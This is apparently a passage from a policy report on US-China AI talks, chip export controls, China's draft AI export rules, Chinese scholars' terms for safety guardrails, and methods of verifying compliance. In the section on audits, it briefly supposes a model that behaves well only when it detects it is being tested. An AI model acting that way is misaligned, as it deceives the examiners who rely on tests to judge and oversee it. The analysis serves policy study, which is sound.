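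These are three different promises. A rule about "any military decisions" would cover a drone choosing which truck to hit. A rule against autonomy in "major military actions" would cover the drone only if it was part of a larger operation, and the two governments would have to define "major". A rule about launching an operation is weaker still, because a general could give the order to begin and then let software choose every target. No army is likely to start a war without an officer's approval, so both governments could keep the third promise without changing anything.

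By any of these descriptions, Bessent's agreement would be wider than the Lima statement, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent spoke of human *involvement*, which is weaker than the human *control* the two governments affirmed in Lima, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it.

The two accounts of Shenzhen do not contradict each other, since keeping AI always under human control would presumably include military AI. Perhaps Xi spoke in general terms and Bessent applied them to weapons, because American officials often mean control of weapons when they talk about human control. Xi may also have agreed to something specific that Beijing left out of its main readout, as it had done with one point about military AI in Lima. Or Bessent, a treasury secretary describing a military agreement on a business channel, may have made it sound firmer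 than it was.

The first of these explanations fits the published texts best. Beijing had declined to endorse the last two REAIM declarations on military AI, so a sudden promise covering all major operations would have been a considerable change, and Chinese officials would have had good reason to publicize it. Bessent's phrase "when it says that both sides agree" suggests he may have had a written text in mind, but neither government is known to have published one. Beijing has not confirmed that its principle of human control applies to conventional military operations, and the claim that it conceded this comes only from an American official.

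Bessent insisted that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that were being used in cyberattacks. A working incident channel would presumably have to handle such attacks.

### The November round and the summit in Miami

On 17 November, two days before the presidents met, the governments still had not announced a date for the next round of the AI Dialogue, according to EconoTimes. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue, so officials might later claim it counted as the November exchange. But neither the Chinese readout nor Bessent's interview described it that way, and a short discussion between presidents would be a poor substitute for a meeting of people who test models. The month ended without any known announcement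 that a separate round had taken place.

Officials may have met quietly. Beijing gave the New York discussion only one sentence, and it might not have mentioned a technical meeting at all. If no round took place, both governments missed the date they had published, and neither is known to have blamed the other. The most ordinary explanation is that the people responsible for the dialogue were also preparing a summit and the trade board's first meeting that month. A shared failure to find a date would be less worrying than a refusal to meet, though the Geneva talks faded away in much the same way.

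The channel was apparently not working either. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report of his speech by the Russian state agency Sputnik, Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries "are establishing" it. Neither government is known to have announced since then that it had named an office, exchanged contact details or sent a test message. Two months is a short time to build a secure line between rival governments, but naming an office to answer it should not take that long.

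The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Washington had removed much of the substance from the summit's agenda and saw it partly as a setting for the two leaders to meet. The presidents still have to settle the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, according to AsiaOne, and the truce expires less than a month after the summit. Both issues will limit the time for AI, but the presidents would need only a few minutes to set a new date for the dialogue and say who will answer the incident line.

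## Chips and export controls in the bargaining, 2025 to 2026

Beijing wants Washington to lift its controls on AI chips, yet it has rationed the chips that Washington agreed to sell. In 2025 it got Washington to suspend an export rule by threatening to restrict rare earths, and a year later it drafted its own export controls on AI. The two governments have traded temporary suspensions of export controls, but neither has made a permanent concession on them.

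### What Beijing has asked for

A week before Biden left office in January 2025, his administration issued a rule limiting exports of AI chips and the parameters of advanced models. The rule sorted countries into tiers and gave close allies the freest access. Guo Jiakun responded on 14 January that AI "should not be a game for wealthy nations and individuals", according to China Daily's *China says to take actions to safeguard interests against US AI restrictions* (2025). He accused Washington of creating hierarchies in AI to preserve its hegemony, and of depriving developing countries, including China, of their right to technological progress.

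Guo counted China as a developing country, which turned a dispute over sales to China into a complaint that many other governments could share. He had some grounds for this, because the rule also limited sales to countries that had no dispute with Washington. The Commerce Ministry objected more narrowly that the rule extended American jurisdiction abroad and interfered with third parties' trade with China. Nine months later, the ministry wrote a rule that interfered in much the same way with third parties' trade with the United States.

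In May 2025 the Trump administration dropped Biden's rule but kept the older controls on sales to China, so Beijing's main request remained unmet. In May 2026 Wang Yi made respect for China's right to development a condition of stability, and by September looser chip controls were among Xi's top requests in Washington. Beijing is not known to have said publicly which chips it wanted most or what it would offer in return.

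Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, supported Beijing's argument at the UN Security Council that week, warning that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg read this as a thinly veiled criticism of the American chip controls.

### The rare earth exchange of 2025

The clearest example of Beijing trading one restriction for another began on 29 September 2025, when Washington announced its Affiliates Rule. US exporters already needed a license to supply foreign companies on the US "entity list." The new rule extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed ones. If a listed electronics group owned 60 percent of a battery maker, for instance, US exporters would now need a license to supply the battery maker too. The rule covered about 20,000 Chinese firms, according to Caixin's *Export Rule That Roped in 20,000 Chinese Firms*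 (2025).

China responded on 9 October with new export controls on five more rare earths, rare earth equipment and technology, lithium batteries, graphite for battery anodes, and superhard materials such as industrial diamonds. The most ambitious control, in the Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM)'s *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), applied to goods that foreign companies made outside China. A foreign manufacturer would need a Chinese permit to export certain magnets, coating materials and components if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 percent or more of their value.

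Suppose a German factory makes a $2,000 motor part whose magnet contains $2 worth of Chinese dysprosium. The dysprosium is exactly 0.1 percent of the part's value, so the factory would have to ask Beijing before shipping the part to Ohio, or even to France. It would also have to give the buyer a declaration passing on the same duty.

The notice barred most exports to foreign militaries and to companies on China's control lists, including subsidiaries in which a listed company held 50 percent or more, the same threshold as in the Affiliates Rule. Beijing would decide case by case whether to allow exports of goods for making advanced chips or for AI research with potential military uses. Chipmakers coat silicon wafers with thin films of metal, some made from materials on the Chinese list, so this clause could have given Beijing influence over the supply of the chips it was unable to buy.

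Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, after their negotiators had worked out terms in Kuala Lumpur. MOFCOM published the Chinese account, which sets the measures side by side:

| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Suspend the Affiliates Rule for one year | Suspend the 9 October controls for one year |
| Tariffs | Remove a 10 percent tariff linked to fentanyl and suspend a 24 percent tariff for another year | Adjust its counter-tariffs to match |
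| Shipping | Suspend measures against Chinese shipping and shipbuilding for one year | Suspend its countermeasures for one year |

The governments released no joint text, but their separate accounts were generally consistent, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement*. Beijing carried out its part quickly. On 7 November it suspended six export control announcements until 10 November 2026, as CGTN's *Chinese commerce ministry suspends some export control measures announced on October 9* (2025) reported. Two days later it suspended a 2024 ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in electronics and weapons.

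Beijing gave up less than the list suggests. The parts of Notice 61 that covered foreign-made goods were not due to take effect until 1 December, so Beijing suspended them before they applied. It also kept its ban on dual-use exports to the American military and made no change to the rare earth licenses it had required since April, as the law firm Pillsbury pointed out. Washington kept its limits on advanced chips. On export controls, both governments were roughly back where they had been in mid-September.

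Still, Beijing had gained a concession on export controls, which Biden administration officials had explained at meetings but would not trade. Suspending the Affiliates Rule was a key Chinese aim in the talks, according to MNI's *US-CHINA*. Chinese negotiators could reasonably conclude that they can use rare earths to win relief from American export controls, or at least from the newest ones. There is no sign that they won any relief from the limits on advanced chips this way.

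The exchange also weakens each government's claim that its controls were for national security. Notice 61 begins by citing national security, yet Beijing suspended it within a month in return for an American concession. Washington had also defended its export controls on security grounds, then suspended one in a trade deal. If both rules did protect security, both governments were willing to trade some of that protection for concessions.

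The two governments could reciprocate easily because their measures were so alike. Each could suspend a rule for the same period, and any exporter could tell within days whether it still needed a license. AI guardrails, which the two governments now discuss within their trade talks, are harder to trade this way. A hotline is supposed to keep working during a dispute, but a suspension is useful to the government that granted it partly because it can end.

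In November 2026 Beijing extended the pause on the October controls by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Washington also formalized the truce extension, Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*. Neither government had permanently repealed the measures it had suspended.

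### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, designed the H20 as a weaker chip that it could legally sell to China. The US government blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025 and agreed in July to let them resume. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had "backdoors" that would let outsiders track it or switch it off. Members of the US Congress had proposed putting location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that the H20 had backdoors, and the regulator published no evidence of any. In August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had advised companies against using the H20, especially for government work.

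Washington later approved exports of the H200, a much more powerful chip, but again few reached China. On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary of commerce responsible for export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). By then Beijing was reportedly preparing to allow limited purchases. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

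By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Beijing granted import licenses for the chips case by case. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reported that each company's American license was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that most of those had to stay outside mainland China. At the end of the month Nvidia still forecast no data-center revenue from China, according to Stan's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026).

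These quantities are useful but not large. If each H200 sustains 400 trillion calculations a second, about 40 percent of its rated speed, 10,000 of them would need about 290 days for a training run of 10²⁶ calculations, and the full 100,000 would need 29 days. Beijing now proposes to treat training runs of that size as sensitive. A company with only the first shipment could train a good model, or run existing ones for many customers, but it would struggle to keep up with the leading American laboratories.

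On 20 November, Bessent described "a paucity of orders from the Chinese on the H200s", which he linked to their efforts to develop their own chips, AsiaOne reported. He thought they were probably many years behind. His description fits the other reports, but the lack of orders doesn't prove that demand is low, because Chinese companies need their government's permission to import the chip.

Officials have two fairly good reasons to hold back. Chinese chipmakers need customers to bring in money and find faults in their chips, and every H200 that ByteDance installs may be a lost sale for Huawei or another Chinese supplier. US policy can also change. A company that had planned around the H20 early in 2025 would have lost its supply in April, got it back in July, and then heard from its own government that it shouldn't buy.

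### How strong an inducement chips still are

Permission to buy the H200 is therefore a weak inducement now. An American negotiator might offer more of the chips in return for, say, joint tests of advanced models, but Beijing already declines to take all the H200s it is allowed to buy. It rationed them even though the H200 is far better than the H20, whose modest performance could have explained Beijing's cool response in July and August 2025.

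Beijing still cares about the controls. Xi was asking for looser ones in September 2026, a month after the first large shipments. American controls have so far helped keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), although Chinese companies are finding ways around them. Beijing would probably be more interested in chips better than the H200, the machines to make them, or a believable promise not to add new restrictions for several years. The promise might be the most useful to Beijing, since it would help Chinese companies plan without making them dependent on Nvidia, but it would also be the hardest for any American president to make credible.

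The condition that most H200s stay abroad may mean that, for now, Beijing wants Chinese companies to train models on American chips overseas, in Malaysia for example, while buying Chinese chips for their data centers at home. The companies would get the computing power, and domestic chipmakers would keep their customers. If that was the plan, it depended on Washington not restricting foreign data centers.

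### The dispute over American models

Beijing has been much less willing to discuss how Chinese companies build their models. In April 2026, American officials accused China of taking AI laboratories' intellectual property. One method at issue in such disputes is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a strong model's answers to a huge number of questions. On 24 April Guo called the American claims "utterly groundless" and told Washington to "discard bias" and stop "technological coercion", according to China Daily's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026).

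The published denial was sweeping, but Guo is not reported to have said whether Chinese companies had distilled American models, whether Beijing thought they should be allowed to, or whether anyone would investigate. The Commerce Ministry gave a fuller answer in October, after Washington had imposed sanctions over alleged theft of trade secrets. It attributed the rapid progress of Chinese AI companies to long-term basic research and sustained investment. That may well be true of the industry as a whole, even if some companies also copied.

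Neither government is known to have reported an agreement on the subject after the September talks. A rule on distillation would test what Beijing means by "fair" competition, because it would have to prohibit specific conduct by Chinese companies.

### China's draft controls on AI

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. Companies could not export a banned technology and would need a license to export a restricted one. The bans would cover AI that generates and mutates malicious code, models trained on what Beijing classes as core national data, and high-performing agents built for defense, critical infrastructure or central government work.

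The restrictions would reach further into ordinary business. A large model's core technology would need a license if the model met any of three tests: at least 10²⁶ calculations in training, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten for capability. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 2026), a Chinese magazine analysis, lists Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 as above the parameter threshold. Agents could also need a license, for example if they reliably broke a job into 20 or more steps.

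Something counts as an export only when the technology itself leaves China. Xinhua's Chinese report on the draft quotes a ministry spokesperson as saying that foreigners could still use restricted models through apps, websites and programming interfaces. In those cases the parameters stay on the Chinese company's machines and the customer gets only answers. Installing the model on a foreign customer's servers would need a license, because the customer would then hold the parameters.

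The draft is most lenient toward open source. It would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. A company publishing a restricted AI technology for the first time would get an automatic license, which the ministry describes as *ji bao ji chu*, roughly "report it and out it goes". DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which Rong says ranks in the top ten, would therefore be exempt because anyone can already download it, while the closed ERNIE 5.0 would not.

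The result is a little strange as a safety measure. A Chinese company would need a license to install a powerful closed model in one Saudi hospital, but could publish the same model for anyone, including criminals, to use with little more than a notification. The notification might matter one day because it would give officials a chance to object before a dangerous release, but the ministry's published answers describe no safety test that a model would have to pass.

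The draft makes more sense as a way to keep companies and unpublished technology under Chinese control. Rong traces it partly to Manus, an AI agent that became popular in the spring of 2025. Its developers moved their headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer, and in December Meta announced it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks. In April 2026 the state planning agency's investment review office prohibited the purchase, and in August Manus announced that the deal was off. The draft would apply export rules from the start when ownership or control of restricted technology is transferred to a foreign buyer.

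The ministry itself justified the controls mainly on safety grounds. It warned that "non-state actors" could use malicious-code tools against critical systems and said the controls would help keep AI always under human control. Bessent had given much the same reason in May for wanting a protocol with China. Both governments say they fear this misuse, and both had started to limit technology transfers because of it without waiting for an agreement.

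Beijing presents the draft as routine, and Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) repeats the assurance that the draft is not directed at any country. The ministry added that every major economy has such controls and that China had followed normal international practice. The defense is fair, but it makes it harder for Beijing to object to export controls on principle. Beijing can still object to how far the American controls go. Unlike Notice 61, the October draft would not require a German company to ask Beijing's permission to sell its own product to France.

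WAICO members would get better terms than other countries. The spokesperson promised "more convenience and support" for technology exports that members need for training, sharing technology and writing rules together. This is one of the first concrete advantages of membership that Beijing has announced, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that WAICO does not divide countries into camps. The consultation on the draft closed on 15 November. Exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since the day the draft was published, and must continue until a final list takes effect.

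Five days after publishing the draft, the Commerce Ministry protested an American order that told federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. A spokesperson called the order discriminatory and said it overstretched the concept of national security, according to *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (Li, 2026). The ministry also said it hoped Washington would "make good use of the China-U.S. AI dialogue mechanism". Although Beijing had suspended other talks because of disputes over Taiwan, this time it asked for more dialogue rather than threatening to suspend it. But it was also proposing to bring a commercial grievance into talks that the presidents had set up to discuss AI's risks and benefits.

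### The American restrictions of November 2026

On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule on "remote access", meaning the use of American chips in data centers abroad. It requires licenses for shipments of advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk that they will be diverted to China. Indonesia and Brazil had signed the WAICO treaty in July. The rule gave Beijing a good example for its argument that the controls hurt developing countries too.

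Guo called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" the next day, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion* (2026). He said it ran counter to what the two sides had agreed and promised "necessary steps". The Commerce Ministry went further by threatening "countermeasures", but only if Washington insisted on going its own way, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). In its Chinese text, the ministry set the same condition and also asked Washington to return to "consultation and cooperation". Xi was due to receive Trump in Shenzhen two days later, and neither ministry threatened the meeting or the AI Dialogue.

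Beijing then passed up a chance to retaliate. Its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was about to expire, and the ban would have returned without any action. On 24 November, eight days after the American rule, Beijing extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. The separate ban on dual-use exports to the American military stayed in place, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under the Commerce Ministry, called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility".

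In 2025, by contrast, Beijing had answered the Affiliates Rule within ten days with some of the broadest export controls it had ever written. The later American rule was narrower, at least on paper, because it regulated shipments to other countries and did not add thousands of Chinese companies to a blacklist. Beijing also had more to lose by November 2026, since it had a truce, a summit to host and another to prepare for in December.

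Beijing's restraint over strategic metals during a dispute over chips is some evidence that it will compete within limits that put it at a disadvantage. The evidence would be stronger if Beijing had promised that restraint. Instead, it granted a two-month reprieve at its own discretion, and it can reimpose the October 2025 controls after 10 January and the ban on metals after 27 January.

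## The terms on which Chinese officials and scholars would accept AI guardrails

Chinese officials have agreed to a few AI guardrails but have not published a list of others they might accept. Chinese scholars have been more forthcoming. The most detailed terms come from Cai Cuihong, a professor of international relations at Fudan University. Cai would let China and the United States compare safety tests and report incidents to each other, but would not let Americans inspect the inner workings of Chinese models.

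### Cai Cuihong's three principles

*Shared safety responsibility* (Cai, 2026) set out these terms in *China Daily* on 15 May, the day after Xi announced constructive strategic stability. They are the view of a scholar, the deputy director of Fudan's center for AI governance, and the newspaper added its usual notice that the article did not necessarily reflect its opinion. No official has publicly adopted the terms, but a state newspaper would probably not have printed them during a summit if officials had found them objectionable.

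Cai assumes that Washington will keep control of key technology and that Beijing will not accept rules written only by Americans. But if each government seeks safety only in a technological lead, both may end up less safe. Cai therefore wants guardrails, including risk alerts, incident reports, compatible technical standards, crisis communication and limits on high-risk uses. Cai says they should be based on reciprocity, boundaries and openness.

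**Reciprocity** means that one country should not write the standards while the other submits to inspection. The two could exchange views on how to classify risks, report incidents and evaluate models. They could also discuss red-teaming, in which testers attack a model on purpose to find its faults, and ways to detect deepfakes and trace where content came from. Cai writes that China can support shared terms for risks, compatible formats for evaluations and exchanges on testing methods. It cannot accept one country's test results as an international standard, or let safety evaluations become a pretext for "intrusive audits of model weights, training data or core engineering parameters". (Weights are a model's trained parameters.)

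Under Cai's terms, if an American institute tested a Chinese model and concluded that it could help a novice make a pathogen, Chinese scientists could ask how the test worked and repeat it themselves. But Beijing would not accept the American result as a reason for other countries to ban the model.

**Boundaries** limit what the two governments treat as a security problem. Cai would discuss cyberattacks, AI-enabled fraud, critical infrastructure, loss of control over autonomous systems, and red lines for AI in nuclear command, but would not let security become an "all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services, scientific exchange or the movement of skilled people. Washington has restricted or considered restricting much of this second list, so an American negotiator would see the principle as an argument against export controls as well as a rule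 for the talks.

**Openness** would give a role to the United Nations, the international standards bodies and groups such as BRICS, so that developing countries help write the rules. This is standard Chinese policy. It conflicts slightly with reciprocity, because two governments are more likely to share sensitive testing methods if they don't have to share them with everyone else.

The refusal of audits limits outside safety testing less than it first appears to. Anyone can already download the weights of China's open models, and many safety tests only require asking a model questions. The refusal matters more for closed models, unreleased models and training data. It also matters if a model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested, since examiners might then need to look inside it. American companies would presumably object just as strongly to Chinese auditors.

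Some of what Cai proposed soon became policy. The two governments agreed in September to set up an incident channel, and by November Bessent expected them to exchange testing practices. This suggests that Cai had a good sense of what Beijing would accept, though officials may not have been following the article, since Washington says it proposed the channel.

### Xiao Qian and the skeptics

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), objects less to particular American demands than to the idea of an AI race. Xiao's *Beyond the AI Race* argues that the idea hides how much both countries depend on shared supply chains, researchers and open-source work. Xiao adds that it rewards speed over safety and makes each side read the other's precautions as hostile moves.

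The last of these objections is the most relevant to guardrails. An AI system can fail in a way that looks deliberate, and faster than officials can investigate. If both governments already think they are in a race, they are more likely to mistake an accident for an attack. Xiao recommends small steps: technical exchanges on safety evaluation, joint or parallel exercises that simulate failures, work on common terms, and a way to communicate about incidents whose cause is uncertain.

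The argument about speed is weaker. Chinese laboratories also compete with one another, as American ones do, and would still hurry if both governments stopped talking about a race. Xiao accepts that competition over capabilities will continue and wants risks to be governed separately. This is sensible for incident reports but harder for tests of dangerous abilities, because they also reveal how capable a model is.

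Li Yan, who directs technology and cybersecurity studies at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank, is more suspicious. In a People's Daily Online article (2026), Li argued that Washington sees leadership in AI as central to its global power. Because blocking trade and research is unpopular, Li wrote, some Americans portray Chinese AI as a security threat to justify containment and recruit allies. On this view, an American warning about a dangerous Chinese model may be the first step toward banning it.

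Li still supports cooperation with the United States on shared risks, but "on the basis of mutual trust". If trust has to come first, the talks may never get far enough to create any. Xiao takes nearly the opposite position in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Chen Qi, another Tsinghua scholar whom People's Daily Online interviewed, suggested starting with non-sensitive areas. That would be easier, but it would leave out weapons, hacking and most of the other dangers that led the two governments to talk.

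Other Chinese experts question why Washington should lead the discussion. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, many of them think China has a fairly comprehensive system for governing AI while the United States lacks even a basic federal one. Some also think Washington tends to ask for guardrails when its lead is small and rely on pressure when its lead is large.

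The first complaint is reasonable, and American officials who want China to test its models would have a better case if American law also required testing. The evidence for the supposed pattern is weaker. In the autumn of 2023, the Biden administration tightened its chip controls and, within a month, agreed to AI talks, so it was using pressure and guardrails together. Bessent has also said the opposite, that the United States can hold talks because it is ahead.

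### What Beijing has conceded so far

Scholars' terms matter only if the government adopts them. The table gives Beijing's public position on each of seven possible concessions as of early December 2026, and the highest authority behind each position.

| Possible concession | Beijing's position | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | Agreed to set up a channel, which is not known to be working | Xi, in the September 2026 summit outcomes |
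| Shared testing methods | Offered in general terms; has not publicly agreed to an exchange with Washington | The 2025 Action Plan; detailed conditions come only from scholars |
| Limits on military AI | Agreed on human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons; supports human control of other weapons in principle, without a detailed commitment | Xi on nuclear weapons; the Defense Ministry on other weapons |
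| Foreign inspection | No known official position; Cai refuses intrusive audits | A scholar |
| Limits on open models | Has offered none and promotes open release | The Action Plan; the Commerce and Science Ministries' draft export rules |
| Limits on training | No known position on a cap or pause | None |
| Safety talks separate from chip controls | Not agreed; raises technology restrictions in the talks, but has not publicly made lifting them a condition for talking | The Foreign Ministry in 2024; the Commerce Ministry in 2026 |

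Beijing's firm agreements cover a warning channel and the decision to use nuclear weapons, and neither restricts what a Chinese laboratory may build. Beijing has not said whether it would accept inspections or limits on training, but Washington has not publicly asked for either, so this silence does not amount to a refusal.

Beijing's general statements go furthest beyond its commitments on military AI. On 11 March 2026, Defense Ministry spokesperson Jiang Bin said that all relevant weapon systems must remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). Jiang was answering a question about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, so the remark was partly a criticism of the United States. In another statement, which appears in Geopolitechs' *China's National Defense Ministry pledges to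 regulate military use of AI*, the ministry offered to help build an international consensus on regulating military AI and promised "absolute human control" over the weapons concerned.

Yet a month before Jiang spoke, China declined to endorse the declaration at the military AI summit in A Coruña. Li Chijiang, an arms control official at the Foreign Ministry, used the meeting to present China's concept of "human-centered" military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Beijing evidently preferred its own statement of the principle to a negotiated text.

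The Shenzhen summit did not clearly change this. In Xinhua's Chinese readout, Trump asks for more cooperation on "super intelligence", but neither he nor Xi mentions military decisions. Two analysts at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had proposed official talks devoted to military AI, building on the Lima statement (Camp and Bachman 2025, *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*). The two governments have not announced any such talks.

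Chips remain one of Beijing's main concerns in the talks. According to Xinhua's Chinese readout, Xi openly acknowledged in Washington in September that the two countries competed in AI, but said that they could cooperate even more and that each should use its strengths rather than "guard against" the other. The remark about guarding was probably aimed at American technology restrictions.

The researchers at Fudan University who reviewed the May summit were more direct. They called chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI talks and wrote that China was unlikely to accept "conditional approval" in place of fair market access. Under rules from January 2026, chips bound for China had to pass through the United States for testing, and Washington took a share of the revenue. Chinese buyers worried that someone might tamper with the chips on the way. This objection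 to one-sided tests of chips resembles Cai's objection to one-sided tests of models.

The researchers are right that outsiders can count licenses and shipments more easily than they can judge a promise about safety. But if chip sales become the test of sincerity, Washington can pass only by giving up a policy it considers necessary for its security. Beijing has so far been more flexible than the researchers' test implies. It agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel while the main chip controls were still in place.

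### Inspection and verification

How much checking a guardrail needs depends on what it requires. A government that receives an incident notice can check its own computers for the intrusion. A ban on training very large models would be much harder to verify, because each government would need a way to know that the other was not training one in secret.

One way to verify compliance is to look for data centers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of verification methods, cites a single study suggesting that outsiders could detect a facility with computing power equal to 10,000 Nvidia H100s, the model before the H200. A site of that size could finish a training run of 10²⁶ calculations in under a year, so a patient government could still do substantial training at a slightly smaller site, which might escape notice.

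Another way is to check where chips are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a method in which a trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 3,000 kilometers in ten milliseconds. The signal has to go there and back, so if the reply arrives within that time, the chip is at most about 1,500 kilometers from the server. The paper classes this method as non-invasive, unlike remote video inspections of data centers, which are relatively invasive to set up.

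Beijing might not agree. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the possibility that the H20 chip could reveal its location, which this method requires. The paper also proposes testing such methods first in export enforcement, then using them to monitor international AI agreements. That makes technical sense, but Beijing would first encounter verification as a way to enforce American controls it opposes. A joint trial on a few chips in both countries would be a better start.

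A chip's location also doesn't show what the chip is doing. To confirm that a data center was serving customers rather than training a forbidden model, inspectors might want records of its work, which could come close to revealing the engineering details Cai wants to protect. *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that commercial interests and sovereignty may stop verification before technical limits do. It leaves open how China and the United States would each check that the other was enforcing an agreement at home.

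Expensive monitoring could make a strict agreement impossible even if both governments wanted one. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in developing the most advanced AI while the supply of computing power keeps growing. If a secret program would need two years to match the most advanced existing AI when the pause begins, it would need only one once its computing power had doubled, so the other government would have half as long to notice and respond. In one of the paper's calculations, halving the cost of monitoring lets cooperation last almost 32 months, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the paper gives a good reason to settle the question of inspection before negotiating a pause.

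For now, few people close to the talks expect anything so ambitious. Asked at a Brookings event in October whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI at this stage, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, replied, "The short answer is no," according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He said the two countries perceive the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges on subjects such as how to test for loss of control or build a secure enclosure that a capable model cannot escape. These would not require either government to accept binding limits.

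Cai's terms allow such exchanges. Scientists in each country could run an agreed test on the same open model and compare results. If the results differed, they would learn something about the test without revealing anything about an unreleased model. Washington would not learn what a secret Chinese model could do, but each side could better judge whether to believe the other's later reports.

### Where the two countries' documents overlap

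The most systematic search for common ground is *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, by Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025). They collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including government policies, company papers and a few drafts by legal scholars. Researchers fluent in both languages read them line by line and sorted 430 passages by the risk or method of governance they discussed. Two authors independently rated the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion.

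| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and officials together |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; models nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarking |
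| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data or computing power; liability; trial schemes |

The two countries agree most on ordinary product safety, less on dangerous capabilities, and least on several measures that would restrict developers. American documents focus on how much a model would add to someone's ability to build a biological or chemical weapon. A Chinese state-linked institute that tests models puts hazardous chemicals under "content security", along with gambling and pornography. A chatbot that refuses to name a poison would pass the Chinese test, but it could fail the American one if it still helped a chemist with the difficult steps in making the poison.

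Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that government talks cover tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep advanced models from non-state actors. They would leave commercial safety standards to separate technical meetings. Bessent later made proposals, in 2026, that were close to the first recommendation.

The study left out international declarations to focus on what each country tells its own people. This helps in judging sincerity, since a government has less reason to impress foreigners in a domestic standard. But only about a third of the Chinese passages came from the party or the state, while nearly half came from companies. Of the American passages, 86 percent came from the government, many of them from a Biden executive order that Trump later rescinded. The study therefore partly compares Chinese companies with an American administration no longer in office.

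Unofficial talks have also produced some common ground. Tsinghua's CISS and Brookings have held 14 rounds of dialogue on AI and international security since October 2019, and each side has published three reports on terminology, according to a June 2026 report by CISS. At the thirteenth round, in Dubai in November 2025, more than 30 participants worked through scenarios and compared what they meant by "loss of control", according to CISS's account of the meeting (2025). They still needed to define the term after six years, which shows how slow this work is. The talks also give officials a glossary they would otherwise have to write themselves.

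### The dispute over good faith

Some American officials and analysts suspect that Beijing uses safety talks to gain time for its AI labs and relief from chip controls. After the Bletchley summit, Bill Drexel suggested that Beijing might be trying to gain time, though he allowed that its concern might be real. Bessent said in May 2026 that Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Neither cited a Chinese document or official describing such a plan.

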